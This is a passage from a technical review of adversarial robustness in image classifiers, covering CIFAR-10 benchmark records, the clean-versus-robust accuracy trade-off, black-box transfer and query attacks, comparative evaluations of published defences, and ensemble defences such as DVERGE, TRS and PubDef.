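| 90% | 90% |

The proof allows unlimited data and computation, so it shows that the trade-off is unavoidable for some classification problems, but not that CIFAR-10 is one of them. The construction depends on a perturbation budget large enough to turn typical examples of one class into typical examples of the other.

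In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang, Cyrus Rashtchian and colleagues measured the distances between CIFAR-10 images of different classes. The closest two training images had an ℓ∞ distance of 0.21, or about 54 steps on the scale of 0 to 255. The closest test and training images were slightly further apart. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps can bring two images at most 16 steps closer, so the regions the attacker can reach around images of different classes do not overlap. A function therefore exists that labels every point in these regions correctly, giving it perfect clean and robust accuracy on these images.

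This shows only that such a function exists. Constructing it requires the correct labels of the test images, which a classifier is supposed to predict. Giving each test image the label of its nearest training image instead classifies well under half of CIFAR-10 correctly. Yang and colleagues concluded that the observed trade-off arises because training methods fail to find smooth enough functions or to generalise from the training images.

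Distances between dataset images also don't show what the altered images between them look like. Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their best network and asked people to classify the images that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimated that people would agree with the original label on only about 90% of attacked test images. In the rest, the attack had changed the image so much that, for example, a horse no longer looked like a horse. A classifier with a perfect score at 8/255, such as the function that Yang and colleagues proved to exist, would therefore have to keep labels that people no longer accept.

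Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute the difficulty to the geometry of what networks learn. They started from random noise and altered it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. They repeated this many times and estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. A "cat" region that extends in nearly every direction will pass close to almost any picture of a dog.

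Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions had higher robust accuracy, though even the most robust network's regions were far above the figure for real images. This is a correlation, and the simplified model that Salvatore and colleagues use to explain it does not account for attacks as small as the budget allows. The model puts a random point at an ℓ2 distance of about 7 from a region that fills the space, but changing every value by 8/255 moves an image an ℓ2 distance of only 1.74. If the explanation is nevertheless right, the classes themselves are not the obstacle to robustness, which agrees with the separation result.

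### The CIFAR-10 record

Clean and robust accuracy have risen together over time. The table tracks the record for robust accuracy at 8/255 on RobustBench. In names like WideResNet-34-10, the first number is the network's depth and the second is its width.

| Year | What was new | Network | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Training on PGD examples | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
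| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| 2019 | Extra photographs without labels | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | Larger network, extra photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10 | 65.88 |
| 2021 | Better data augmentation | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.23 | 66.58 |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2023 | Redesigned network, same number of images | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
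| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Only TRADES gained robustness by giving up clean accuracy. The later entries changed the data or the network, which reduced the trade-off but did not eliminate it. The 2024 network's clean error (6.32%) is half that of the 2018 network, and its boundary error (19.97%) is less than half.

**Synthetic data** made the largest difference. Adversarial training tends to overfit. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), CIFAR-10 networks trained by six earlier methods were 7 to 10 points more accurate under PGD on the training images than on the test images. Generative models can supply new training images in any quantity. On a WideResNet-70-16, AutoAttack accuracy was 57.20% with no additional images, 64.25% with 1 million synthetic ones and 66.11% with 100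 million. With 50 million images from a newer generator, AutoAttack accuracy reached 70.69%, and clean accuracy rose from 88.74% to 93.25%. These results come from papers with different training recipes, so the images may not explain all of the improvement, but their quality seems to have mattered more than their number.

Increasing network size improved robustness more than clean accuracy. A 2021 paper reports results for three sizes of network trained with 100 million synthetic images. From the smallest, a PreActResNet-18, to the largest, a WideResNet-70-16, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 58.63% to 66.11%, while clean accuracy rose from 87.35% to 88.74%. Larger models also tend to do better under AutoAttack on ImageNet, according to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

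Bartoldson and colleagues worked out how far this can go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, then fitted

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. More of either shrinks its own term but leaves E, and poorer images raise both B and E. The fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, about where people do. Getting there would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, around a billion times as many as their record network needed. The prediction extrapolates a very long way from the data, and it assumes current training methods and architectures.

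**Vision transformers** have not set the robustness record on CIFAR-10. The best one on the leaderboard, XCiT-L12, has 91.73% clean accuracy and 57.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, transformers are among the leaders, but their design seems to contribute little. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists robust accuracies of 59.56% for a transformer (Swin-L) and 58.48% for a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-L), both from the same defence paper and nearly equal in size.

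**Mixtures** of an ordinary and a robust network have the highest clean accuracy among the leading entries. The simplest kind averages their probabilities:

p(x) = (1 − α) · p_ordinary(x) + α · p_robust(x)

Suppose α = 0.8, so the mixture weights the robust network's probabilities by 0.8 and the ordinary network's by 0.2. If the robust network gives a cat image 0.45 for "cat" and 0.50 for "dog", and the ordinary one gives 0.99 and 0.01, the mixture gives 0.56 and 0.40 and correctly predicts "cat". An attacker can make the ordinary network give "dog" a probability of 1, but this adds at most 0.2 to the lead of "dog" in the mixture. The mixture therefore still predicts "cat" if the robust network puts "cat" more than 0.25 ahead, since 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Mixing works when the robust network has high confidence on the attacked images it gets right and low confidence on the clean images it gets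 wrong.

MixedNUTS (2024) reshapes the robust network's outputs to exaggerate that difference. It has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% accuracy under the strongest known attack. An earlier mixture, which uses a third network to choose α for each image, has 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% under attack. Robust networks of the same size trained with 50 million synthetic images have about 93.3% clean accuracy and 71% under attack, so mixing raises clean accuracy by about 2 points and lowers robust accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

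### The current leader

The 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues was still first on the leaderboard in April 2026, and in July Bunzel found no entry newer than 2024. The leaderboard depends on submissions, so it could be missing a better model. Two results from 2026 come close in some respect, but neither clearly improves on the 2024 network.

Luo and colleagues train networks to rely less on misleading backgrounds. Their best CIFAR-10 network, trained with 200,000 synthetic images, reaches 91.08% clean accuracy and 62.17% AutoAttack accuracy. They present this as almost equal to the 2021 network trained with 100 million synthetic images, which they list at 62.20%, but that network's AutoAttack accuracy on RobustBench is 66.11%. Their network is therefore about 4 points less robust, which is still a good result with one five-hundredth as many synthetic images.

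Dou and colleagues' purifier beats the record under AutoAttack but falls far below it under PGD with exact gradients. It also would not qualify for the leaderboard. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, accepts only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop at test time, because defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder.

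### What the cost looks like against ordinary networks

The measured loss in clean accuracy depends on which classifier the robust network is compared with. The record network has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, which is 1.1 points below RobustBench's undefended WideResNet-28-10 and 5.8 points below the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which scores 99.50%. The record network makes more than twelve times as many errors as that best classifier.

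Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of robust networks with that of ordinary networks of the same design. Across 96 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, the robust networks were 7.59 points less accurate on average. More than half of these models, including the widely used WideResNet-70-16, had no published accuracy for an ordinary version, so Bunzel substituted a related network. The 41 models with exact matches lost an average of 7.92 points, with a range from 2.18 to 15.76. The average loss was 3.50 points under the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 17.47 points on CIFAR-100.

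These averages include many older models, so they overstate the loss of clean accuracy with the best current method. But they may also understate it, because many robust networks were trained on millions of synthetic images that weren't used to train the ordinary ones, and the same data might have made an ordinary network more accurate.

Accuracy on clean test images doesn't capture all the accuracy that adversarial training can lose. Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks managed 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Adversarial training does improve average accuracy across many kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, but a service that expects foggy pictures could lose far more accuracy than it would on clean ones.

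### What it buys against black-box attacks

Attackers do much worse against an adversarially trained network when they don't have its weights. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani and colleagues ran nine transfer attacks and four query attacks on ImageNet networks, using ordinary networks as surrogates, 5,000 images and a budget of 4/255. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. LGV is a transfer attack that varies the surrogate's weights, while TREMBA and BASES combine surrogates with queries.

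| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 90.11 | 2.92 | 1.03 |
| BASES | 81.08 | 2.83 | 1.26 |
| TREMBA | 89.56 | 3.56 | 1.25 |
| Square Attack | over 40 | 16.05 | 8.65 |
| AutoAttack (white-box) | not reported | 43.84 | 25.98 |

Even plain adversarial training protected the ResNet-50, a 2020 model, against almost every attack except Square Attack, which needs no surrogate. Newer training methods helped further, but a larger network did not always help. Going from Swin-B to the larger Swin-L reduced AutoAttack's success rate from 27.14% to 25.98% and left Square Attack's unchanged at about 8.7%.

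The very low success rates for the surrogate-based attacks partly reflect a poor choice of surrogate. When Djilani and colleagues switched to robust surrogates, success against robust targets rose by about 6.4 points on average. The success rate of BASES on Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, overtaking Square Attack. One of its new surrogates was a Swin-B from the same defence paper as the target, an unusually close match that a real attacker might not have. Fenaux and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

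A mixture of an ordinary ConvNeXt and a robust Swin-L had the second-highest white-box robust accuracy of the nine defended networks, yet several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that this is because its ordinary half resembles the attacker's ordinary surrogates. A transferred image that fools the ordinary half can change the mixture's prediction when the robust half has low confidence, and the robust half has low confidence on the very images that mixing was meant to help classify. Nobody has shown that the CIFAR-10 mixtures share this weakness, but they have the same structure.

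For CIFAR-10, Luo and colleagues report transfers between networks trained with their method. They apparently printed source and target the wrong way round, since the published labels would give a VGG-16 79.54% accuracy under attack and only 71.18% without one. With the labels reversed, the accuracies in per cent are:

| Target | Surrogate | No attack | AutoAttack on the target | AutoAttack, transferred | Strongest transferred attack |
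|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | WideResNet-28-10 | 71.18 | 47.03 | 61.12 | 55.47 |
| VGG-16 | Inception v3 | 71.18 | 47.03 | 57.61 | 52.89 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | ResNet-50 | 85.92 | 54.56 | 68.92 | 62.41 |

Whichever way the labels are assigned, AutoAttack did less damage when transferred than when run directly on the target. It also transferred less well than PGD. One likely reason is that the standard AutoAttack program returns the original image when it fails to fool the surrogate, so the target receives that image unaltered, whereas PGD always submits an altered image.

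### Why black-box accuracy is higher than AutoAttack accuracy

Part of the difference arises because AutoAttack includes a run of Square Attack, so accuracy under AutoAttack can never exceed accuracy under that run alone. The rest depends on how useful the weights are to an attacker. Adversarial training normally leaves gradients informative, unlike defences that mask them, so access to the weights is a real advantage.

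Adversarial training weakens transfer attacks in two ways. It makes the loss change more slowly around each image, so a given perturbation does less harm. It also changes which patterns the network relies on, so the gradient of a normally trained surrogate points in a less useful direction. Using an adversarially trained surrogate largely corrects the direction but doesn't make the target's loss any steeper.

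Query attacks can use the target's scores to choose the direction of a perturbation, but only roughly. This is good enough on an ordinary network, where a small part of the perturbation budget is usually sufficient. The images that remain breakable after adversarial training often need nearly the whole budget and well-chosen directions. A random search may not find those directions within its query limit, while PGD computes them from the gradient.

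## Which defences held up when many were tested side by side?

The designers of a defence usually choose which attacks to run on it and which other defences to compare it with. Two large studies instead each ran the same attacks on many published CIFAR-10 defences. In 2019, Dong and colleagues tested eight models against white-box, transfer, score-based and label-only attackers, and published the results in 2020. Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences in 2020 against transfer attackers who could first query the target, and revised the study in 2021. Stronger attacks have since lowered several of the studies' figures, but the two still seem to cover a wider range of defences than any later test on this dataset.

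### Eight models, four kinds of attacker

Dong and colleagues used the designers' own code and weights, and attacked all 10,000 test images. They included an undefended ResNet-56, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues (PGD training) and a TRADES network. Three other models represent different families of defence:

- JPEG compression discards fine detail from each image before the ResNet-56 classifies it, in the hope that the perturbation goes with it.
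- Random self-ensemble (RSE) adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions over several noisy runs.
- Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) trains three ResNet-110 networks together. They learn to agree on the correct class and to differ in how they rank the wrong ones, so that an image that fools one should not fool the others.

The white-box attackers adapted to these defences, using an approximate gradient for JPEG compression and an averaged one for RSE. The score-based attackers had 20,000 queries per image. One of their methods, NATTACK, learns a normal distribution around the image, most of whose samples fool the target, instead of estimating a gradient at a single point.

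The table gives accuracy in per cent at 8/255. BIM is PGD without the random start, run here for 20 steps. The transfer column shows the lowest accuracy across four transfer attacks.

| Model | Clean | FGSM (white-box) | BIM (white-box) | Transfer | NES (scores) | NATTACK (scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.6 | 21.6 | 0.0 | 70.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD training | 87.3 | 56.0 | 48.3 | 70.0 | 65.5 | 48.6 |
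| TRADES | 84.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| JPEG compression | 80.9 | 31.2 | 3.2 | 58.9 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Random self-ensemble | 86.1 | 29.0 | 23.5 | 59.8 | 79.7 | 48.6 |
| Diversity ensemble (ADP) | 94.1 | 56.0 | 12.2 | 70.4 | 12.1 | 2.4 |

Only the two adversarially trained networks kept their accuracy above 48% under every attack in this comparison. AutoAttack later reduced them to 44.04% and 53.08%, still far above the other defences' accuracy here. With 20,000 queries and access only to the networks' scores, NATTACK lowered the accuracy of both about as much as 20 steps of BIM, the white-box attack.

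JPEG compression reduced clean accuracy by almost 12 points and gave the network almost no protection. The diversity ensemble had the highest clean accuracy and tied with PGD training at 56.0% under FGSM. Its accuracy fell to 12.2% under BIM and to 2.4% under NATTACK, which doesn't use the weights, so even the BIM result overstated its robustness.

The last two models did worse than adversarial training. DeepDefense, a five-layer network trained with a penalty for being fooled by small perturbations, had 79.7% accuracy on clean images and zero under BIM. A network with provable guarantees, trained for a perturbation budget of only 2/255, had 66.3% clean accuracy, and its accuracy under attack never fell below 32.9%.

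The transfer column is much less informative than the others. The undefended network scores level with PGD training there because Dong and colleagues built their transfer attacks on the TRADES network (or on the PGD-trained one when TRADES was the target). They chose these surrogates because examples from the other models rarely fooled either network. But adversarially trained surrogates are a poor match for ordinary targets, and attacks built on an ordinary surrogate would probably have done far more damage to the undefended network and the diversity ensemble. Fenaux and colleagues later found an exception. When they built the LGV attack on their strongest defended surrogate, undefended CIFAR-10 targets misclassified 95.48% of images. They think this is because LGV keeps training the surrogate at a high learning rate, which may undo its defence.

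### How random self-ensemble came first and fourth

RSE kept 79.7% accuracy under NES, 13 points more than TRADES, and 78.7% under SPSA. It tied with PGD training at 48.6% under NATTACK, and kept 23.5% under the adapted white-box attack, less than half as much as PGD training. A paper that tested only NES and SPSA could therefore have presented RSE as the best of the eight defences.

The size of the perturbations NES needed against RSE shows that the attack was failing. Dong and colleagues also measured the smallest budget at which each attack succeeded on each image. Against RSE, the median was 0.293 for NES, or about 75 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and 0.018 for the white-box attack, or less than 5 steps. Most CIFAR-10 images are unrecognisable well before 75 steps, so no classifier could be as robust as the NES result implies.

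NES fails because it relies on small differences between scores. In these tests it compared the scores at two points along a random direction, 0.001 either side of the current image, and divided the difference by 0.002. That division multiplies any random variation in the scores by 500, so the noise in RSE's scores can easily hide the slope. NATTACK spreads its samples much more widely, which probably makes the real differences between scores large enough to detect despite the noise.

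Dong and colleagues concluded that randomised defences are quite resistant to query attacks, because the defences' random outputs make the attacker's estimated directions unreliable. Their results support this for NES and SPSA but much less for NATTACK. RSE also held up well against two label-only attacks, Boundary Attack and an evolutionary search, under an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. The table omits these label-only results because the paper reports them only as curves.

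Keeping the weights hidden still gave RSE some protection, since its accuracy under the best query attack was 25 points higher than under the white-box attack. These tests can't show how well that protection would hold up against a better query attack.

### Two curves, and why rankings cross

A single accuracy at a single budget can mislead, so Dong and colleagues recommend plotting two curves.

The first curve shows accuracy against the perturbation budget. For every test image, the tester repeatedly halves the range of possible budgets to find the smallest one at which the attack succeeds. Accuracy at any budget is the share of images that need a larger one. Suppose the smallest successful budgets for five images on model A are 2, 6, 9, 30 and 40, in units of 1/255. Suppose also that model B misclassifies one image even without an attack, and the other four need budgets of 10, 12, 14 and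 16.

| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 8 | 60% | 80% |
| 20 | 40% | 0% |

Model A has some very fragile images and some very tough ones, while model B's images are nearly all equally fragile. Their curves cross twice, so neither model is better at every budget.

PGD training and TRADES follow the same pattern. PGD training has higher clean accuracy, TRADES is ahead under white-box attack at a budget of 0.05, and PGD training is ahead again at 0.15. PGD training's lead at 0.15 matters little in practice, because that budget lets each colour value change by up to 38 steps, almost five times the usual limit, which leaves the images nearly unrecognisable. TRADES is more robust for a service worried about changes that people would not notice.

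The second curve shows accuracy against attack strength, meaning the number of steps or queries. The diversity ensemble and PGD training tie under FGSM, which takes one step, but are 36 points apart under BIM, which takes 20. Dong and colleagues treat a defence that collapses after 100 steps as more resistant than one that collapses after 10. This extra resistance helps against a query attacker, who must query the model for every attempt, but very little against an attacker with the weights, who can run 90 more steps in a moment.

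### Nine defences against surrogates trained on their answers

Mahmood and colleagues wanted to know how much each defence adds by itself, so they left out adversarial training, which a designer can combine with almost any of the nine defences. They built most of the defences on the same ResNet-56, which has 92.78% clean accuracy when undefended. In the 2021 version of their paper, they give the perturbation budget as 0.05 (12.75/255), about 1.6 times the usual one.

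One attacker trained a surrogate on the original training images and labels, without querying the target. The others had 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the training images, and trained the surrogate on the labels the target assigned to these and to synthetic images. With all 50,000 images and four rounds of labelling, this takes at least 200,000 queries. The surrogate was a small network with four convolutional layers. Mahmood and colleagues ran six attack methods on each surrogate, in targeted and untargeted form.

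Their measure is the accuracy improvement:

A = D − V

Here D is the defended network's accuracy on adversarial examples, and V is the undefended network's accuracy under the same kind of attack. If an attack leaves the undefended network at 26% accuracy and the defended one at 40%, the defence gains 14 points.

The table shows the gains under untargeted MIM, the attack that lowered the undefended network's accuracy the most. The first row gives that network's accuracy. All figures are in percentage points, and the last three columns differ in how much training data the attacker has.

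| Defence | How it works | Clean accuracy | 1% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | Ordinary ResNet-56 | 92.8 | 79.3 | 59.7 | 25.9 |
| Diversity ensemble (ADP) | Three networks that rank the wrong classes differently | 94.3 | −6.2 | −18.5 | −11.2 |
| Error-correcting codes | Four networks jointly output a code for each class | 89.1 | +14.0 | −18.3 | −3.0 |
| k-winners-take-all | Only the largest outputs of each layer survive | 87.5 | −1.8 | −25.8 | −12.4 |
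| Distribution classifier | A second model judges the scores for many randomly resized copies | 83.2 | +0.7 | −11.2 | −1.0 |
| ComDefend | Neural networks compress and rebuild the image | 88.5 | +10.9 | +7.8 | +8.4 |
| Feature distillation | JPEG compression adjusted to suit neural networks | 71.3 | −3.6 | −14.6 | +13.8 |
| Barrage, 1 transformation | One random alteration of the image | 85.7 | +10.3 | +8.9 | +13.9 |
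| Barrage, 10 transformations | Ten random alterations in random order | 48.7 | −32.5 | −20.8 | +12.3 |
| The Odds are Odd | Rejects an image if added noise shifts its scores suspiciously | 71.4 | +10.4 | +16.1 | +31.9 |
| Buffer Zones, 2 networks | Rejects an image unless both networks agree | 85.1 | +10.3 | +23.1 | +49.3 |
| Buffer Zones, 8 networks | Rejects an image unless all eight agree | 75.7 | +20.0 | +37.4 | +66.7 |

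When the attacker had all the training data, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy under attack by less than 25 points, whichever attack method was used. The exceptions were Buffer Zones and The Odds are Odd, whose most effective versions lowered clean accuracy by 17 and 21 points, respectively. Several defences reduced accuracy under attack. The diversity ensemble's losses reached 21.6 points when the attacker had 75% of the data, and Mahmood and colleagues had no explanation for them.

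Adding more transformations to the barrage of random transforms lowered clean accuracy and did not always increase the gain. The defence draws on ten groups of alterations, such as swirling, zooming, noise and changes of colour. Going from one transformation to four raised the gain from 13.9 to 18.4 points but cut clean accuracy from about 86% to 75%. With all ten, clean accuracy was about 48% and the gain only 12.3 points. This may be partly because the designers developed the barrage for ImageNet, and a 32 by 32 image has less detail to lose. Mahmood and colleagues also had to rebuild it without the designers' code, although they followed the designers' advice.

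A defence's gain can rise while the defence gets weaker, because the gain also depends on the undefended network's score. As the attacker's data grew from 1% to 100%, the score of Buffer Zones with eight networks fell from 99.3% to 92.6%, but its gain rose from 20.0 to 66.7 points because the undefended network's score fell much further. No defence can reach the 25-point threshold against the weakest attacker, because the undefended network scores 79.3% and a perfect defence would gain only 20.7 points.

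### What the accuracy improvement leaves out

The attacks that used queries apparently started only from images that the defence had already classified correctly. Feature distillation has 71.3% clean accuracy and never rejects an image, so a harmless attack on a random sample of images would leave its accuracy near 71%. But it scored 96.6% under an untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack with queries, which makes very small changes that rarely transfer. When the attacker made no queries, it scored 67.5%, which is consistent with a random sample.

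If so, the gains in the table don't include the mistakes a defence causes on clean images. Multiplying each score by the corresponding clean accuracy gives a rough estimate for the whole test set. The undefended network then has about 24% robust accuracy under untargeted MIM and feature distillation has about 28%, so feature distillation's gain shrinks from 13.8 points to about 4. The barrage of ten transformations has about 19%, so its gain of 12.3 points becomes a loss.

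### How refusals raise the score

Buffer Zones and The Odds are Odd can mark an image as adversarial instead of labelling it. *BUZz* (2019) introduced Buffer Zones, which uses several networks and gives each its own secret transformations to resize the image and change its pixel values. To succeed, an attack must make every network give the same wrong label. The defence doesn't label an image when the networks disagree, and the regions where they disagree form a buffer between the classes. Ordinary images can also fall into the buffer, so clean accuracy drops as networks are added.

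Mahmood and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the defence gives a wrong label. A refusal to label an image therefore counts as a success for the defence when the image is adversarial, and apparently as an error when the image is ordinary. Buffer Zones with eight networks scored 92.6% under the strongest version of untargeted MIM, well above its clean accuracy of 75.7%.

The Carlini–Wagner attack without queries was practically harmless, leaving the undefended network at 92.3%, almost exactly its clean accuracy. Buffer Zones scored 99.8% against it, but the defence labels only about 76% of ordinary images correctly, so roughly 24 of those points must come from refusals.

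A defence that refused every image would score 100% under any attack. Against the attacker with all the training data, it would gain 74.1 points, more than Buffer Zones. It would also be useless as a classifier, which its clean accuracy would show but the gain alone would not.

A refusal may do no harm if a person then looks at the image, but if the attacker only wants to stop the system from recognising something, a refusal works as well as a wrong label. A fair account would give the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, separately for ordinary and attacked images. The published tables combine right answers and refusals for attacked images, so they give only an upper limit on the share labelled correctly. By the rough conversion above, that limit is about 70% of all test images for Buffer Zones under untargeted MIM, and the true share could be much lower.

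Refusals also weaken the attack. The surrogate has no class for "refused", so the attacker discards every image that the target rejects and trains on the rest. Buffer Zones with eight networks scored 89.2% against the attacker who made no queries and 92.6% against the one who made at least 200,000. The difference in starting images may explain part of this gap. Mahmood and colleagues found that querying also made the attack on Buffer Zones less effective on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, although it helped the attacker against nearly every other defence there. They suggest that the discarded images are the reason. They did not settle whether a surrogate that learns to predict refusals would do better, but an attacker who knew about the defence would surely try one.

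The study also has a conflict of interest, because three of its four authors had designed Buffer Zones, the defence that performed best. Nobody in the study had a reason to attack Buffer Zones as hard as an outsider would. The team did publish its code and explain its counting rules, which makes it possible to find the problems above.

The same group did use a stronger attack in a follow-up, *Besting the black-box* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021). They renamed the idea "barrier zones" and compared it with ten other defences under 14 black-box attacks, including label-only ones and a new attack that was at least 30% more effective than the original method of Papernot and colleagues. They report more than 85% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, that is about as high as the clean accuracy of Buffer Zones with two networks and well above that of the version with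 eight, so they probably count refusals as successes here too.

### Where the studies agree and what they leave out

The diversity ensemble is the only defence tested in both studies, and it failed in both. Fixed image compression also did badly in both studies, one of which tested JPEG and the other feature distillation. Every defence with a large gain in robustness lost clean accuracy, from 5 points for PGD training to 21 points for The Odds are Odd.

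Neither study tested the other's best defences. Dong and colleagues included no defence that can refuse to classify an input, and Mahmood and colleagues included no adversarially trained network. The defences can't be compared across the two papers either, because the studies used different budgets and surrogates. The undefended network kept an accuracy of about 70% under transfer attacks in one study and between 26% and 79% in the other.

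Mahmood and colleagues also left out query attacks on individual images, on the grounds that even a little randomness defeats such attacks. But five of their nine defences, including the diversity ensemble, use no randomness at test time. Their surrogate attack, with all the training data, reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 14.7%, while NATTACK had reduced it to 2.4% with a smaller budget. Square Attack had similarly cut the accuracy of k-winners-take-all to about 20% at 8/255. A direct query attack can therefore do more damage than the surrogate attacks in this study when a defence always gives the same answer to the same image. Buffer Zones is also such a defence, because its transformations are fixed.

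The study also omits white-box attacks, though Tramèr and colleagues had already used them to break four of the nine defences: the diversity ensemble, error-correcting codes, k-winners-take-all and The Odds are Odd. The Odds are Odd still gained 31.9 points here, so a defence that fails against an attacker with the weights can still hinder one without them.

### Recent tests

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated either comparison with current defences and all four kinds of attacker. The closest is one by Fenaux and colleagues, which used only transfer attacks. Without an attack, their defended CIFAR-10 networks averaged 87.72% accuracy, about 6 points below the 94.02% of the undefended ones. Under the attack that lowered each group's accuracy most, the defended networks averaged 70.53%, about 69 points above the 1.57% of the undefended ones.

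Those averages can't show which kind of defence works best, because Fenaux and colleagues do not report results for each kind separately. All the defended networks come from RobustBench, whose rules exclude randomised defences, so the test includes nothing like random self-ensemble or the barrage.

Two papers from 2026 partly fill that gap for score-based attacks. Dashtbani and colleagues compared defences on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 queries each, and assumed an attacker who knows how the defence works but not which random values it draws. Javeri and colleagues compared their own defence with five others, using a perturbation limit of 12.75/255 and a limit of 1,000 queries. In both papers, the designers of a new defence chose the settings and the defences to compare it with. Neither comparison includes the transfer attacks that were so effective against the weaker defences in the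 older studies.

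## Can a model resist transfer attacks without losing clean accuracy?

Adversarial training trains a network to resist every change within the budget, because an attacker with the weights could choose any of them. An attacker who relies on transfer can only use changes that fool some other network. Defending against transfer alone is therefore easier, and several groups have tried to do it while keeping nearly all of the clean accuracy.

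### Ensembles whose members fail differently

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) attributes transfer to shared non-robust features, which are faint patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can change. Adversarial training reduces a network's reliance on these features, which lowers its clean accuracy. DVERGE lets each member of an ensemble use some of them, but trains the members to rely on different ones. An attack that fools one member should then leave the others correct, and the ensemble's averaged prediction should usually stay correct too.

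After ordinary training on clean images, DVERGE works as follows:

1. Take a picture of a dog, x_s, and an unrelated picture of a cat, x.
2. Alter the dog picture within a budget until one of member 1's hidden layers responds to it much as it responds to the cat. In symbols, find the image z₁ that minimises ‖f₁(z₁) − f₁(x)‖₂² with ‖z₁ − x_s‖∞ ≤ ε, where f₁ is the layer's output. The result still looks like a dog, but member 1 tends to label it "cat".
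3. Train the other members to label the altered picture "dog".
4. Do the same with each of the other members as the one that the altered picture fools.

Member i therefore minimises

Σ L(θᵢ, zⱼ, y_s), summed over the other members j

where y_s is the label of the dog picture. Member 2 can achieve a low loss by relying on patterns that member 1 ignores, even fragile ones. Adversarial training doesn't allow this, because it attacks each network through that network's own weaknesses.

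In a DVERGE ensemble of three small CIFAR-10 networks, only 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one member also fooled another, at a perturbation budget of 0.03 (7.65/255). For ADP, an earlier diversity ensemble, the figure was 60% to 70%. Yang and colleagues also tested whole ensembles, counting an image as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 transferred adversarial versions correctly. DVERGE beat the earlier ensembles at every ensemble size they tried, but all the surrogates in that test were undefended ensembles. Larger perturbations still broke DVERGE, as Yang and colleagues expected, because the method spreads weaknesses among the members without removing them.

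*TRS* (2021) starts from the gradient explanation of transfer. If two members' gradients are at right angles, a small step that harms one should barely affect the other. But a gradient describes the loss only close to one image. Where the loss surface curves sharply, the gradients can turn within a few steps, and the members may share an adversarial example a little further away. TRS therefore penalises both the similarity of the gradients and their size. For members F and G, the penalty is

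λₐ · |cos(∇L_F, ∇L_G)| + λ_b · max over ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ δ of (‖∇L_F(x̂)‖₂ + ‖∇L_G(x̂)‖₂)

The absolute value makes training favour gradients at right angles to each other. Without it, training would favour opposite gradients, and the members' predictions would conflict. The second term takes a maximum to find the steepest point near each training image, because a loss surface can be flat at the image itself and steep beside it.

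The proof behind the method shows why gradient size matters. It gives an upper bound on the chance that a targeted attack fools both members, and the bound falls as the following term falls:

ε · B · (1 + √((1 + S)/2))

Here B is an upper bound on the size of the gradients, and S is the highest cosine between them. Reducing S from 1 (identical gradients) to 0 (perpendicular gradients) lowers the bracketed expression only from 2 to 1.71, while halving B halves the whole term.

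In experiments on CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained with the cosine penalty alone had 0.0% accuracy under white-box PGD at a budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual size. DVERGE had 37.1% and the full TRS method 50.5%. At 0.02, DVERGE fell to 10.5% and TRS to 15.1%. Under one-step FGSM at 0.02, however, the cosine-only ensemble scored 56.1% and TRS 44.2%, so a test using only FGSM would have ranked the less robust ensemble higher.

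### PubDef's attacker

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, drop the ensemble and train a single network against the surrogates that an attacker is most likely to use. They presented the method, PubDef, at a conference in 2024. It is designed for a narrowly defined attacker, who

- can download any public model for the task and run any known transfer attack on it,
- can't train or fine-tune a network and doesn't have the target's weights or training set,
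- can submit altered images to the target but can't run a long query attack.

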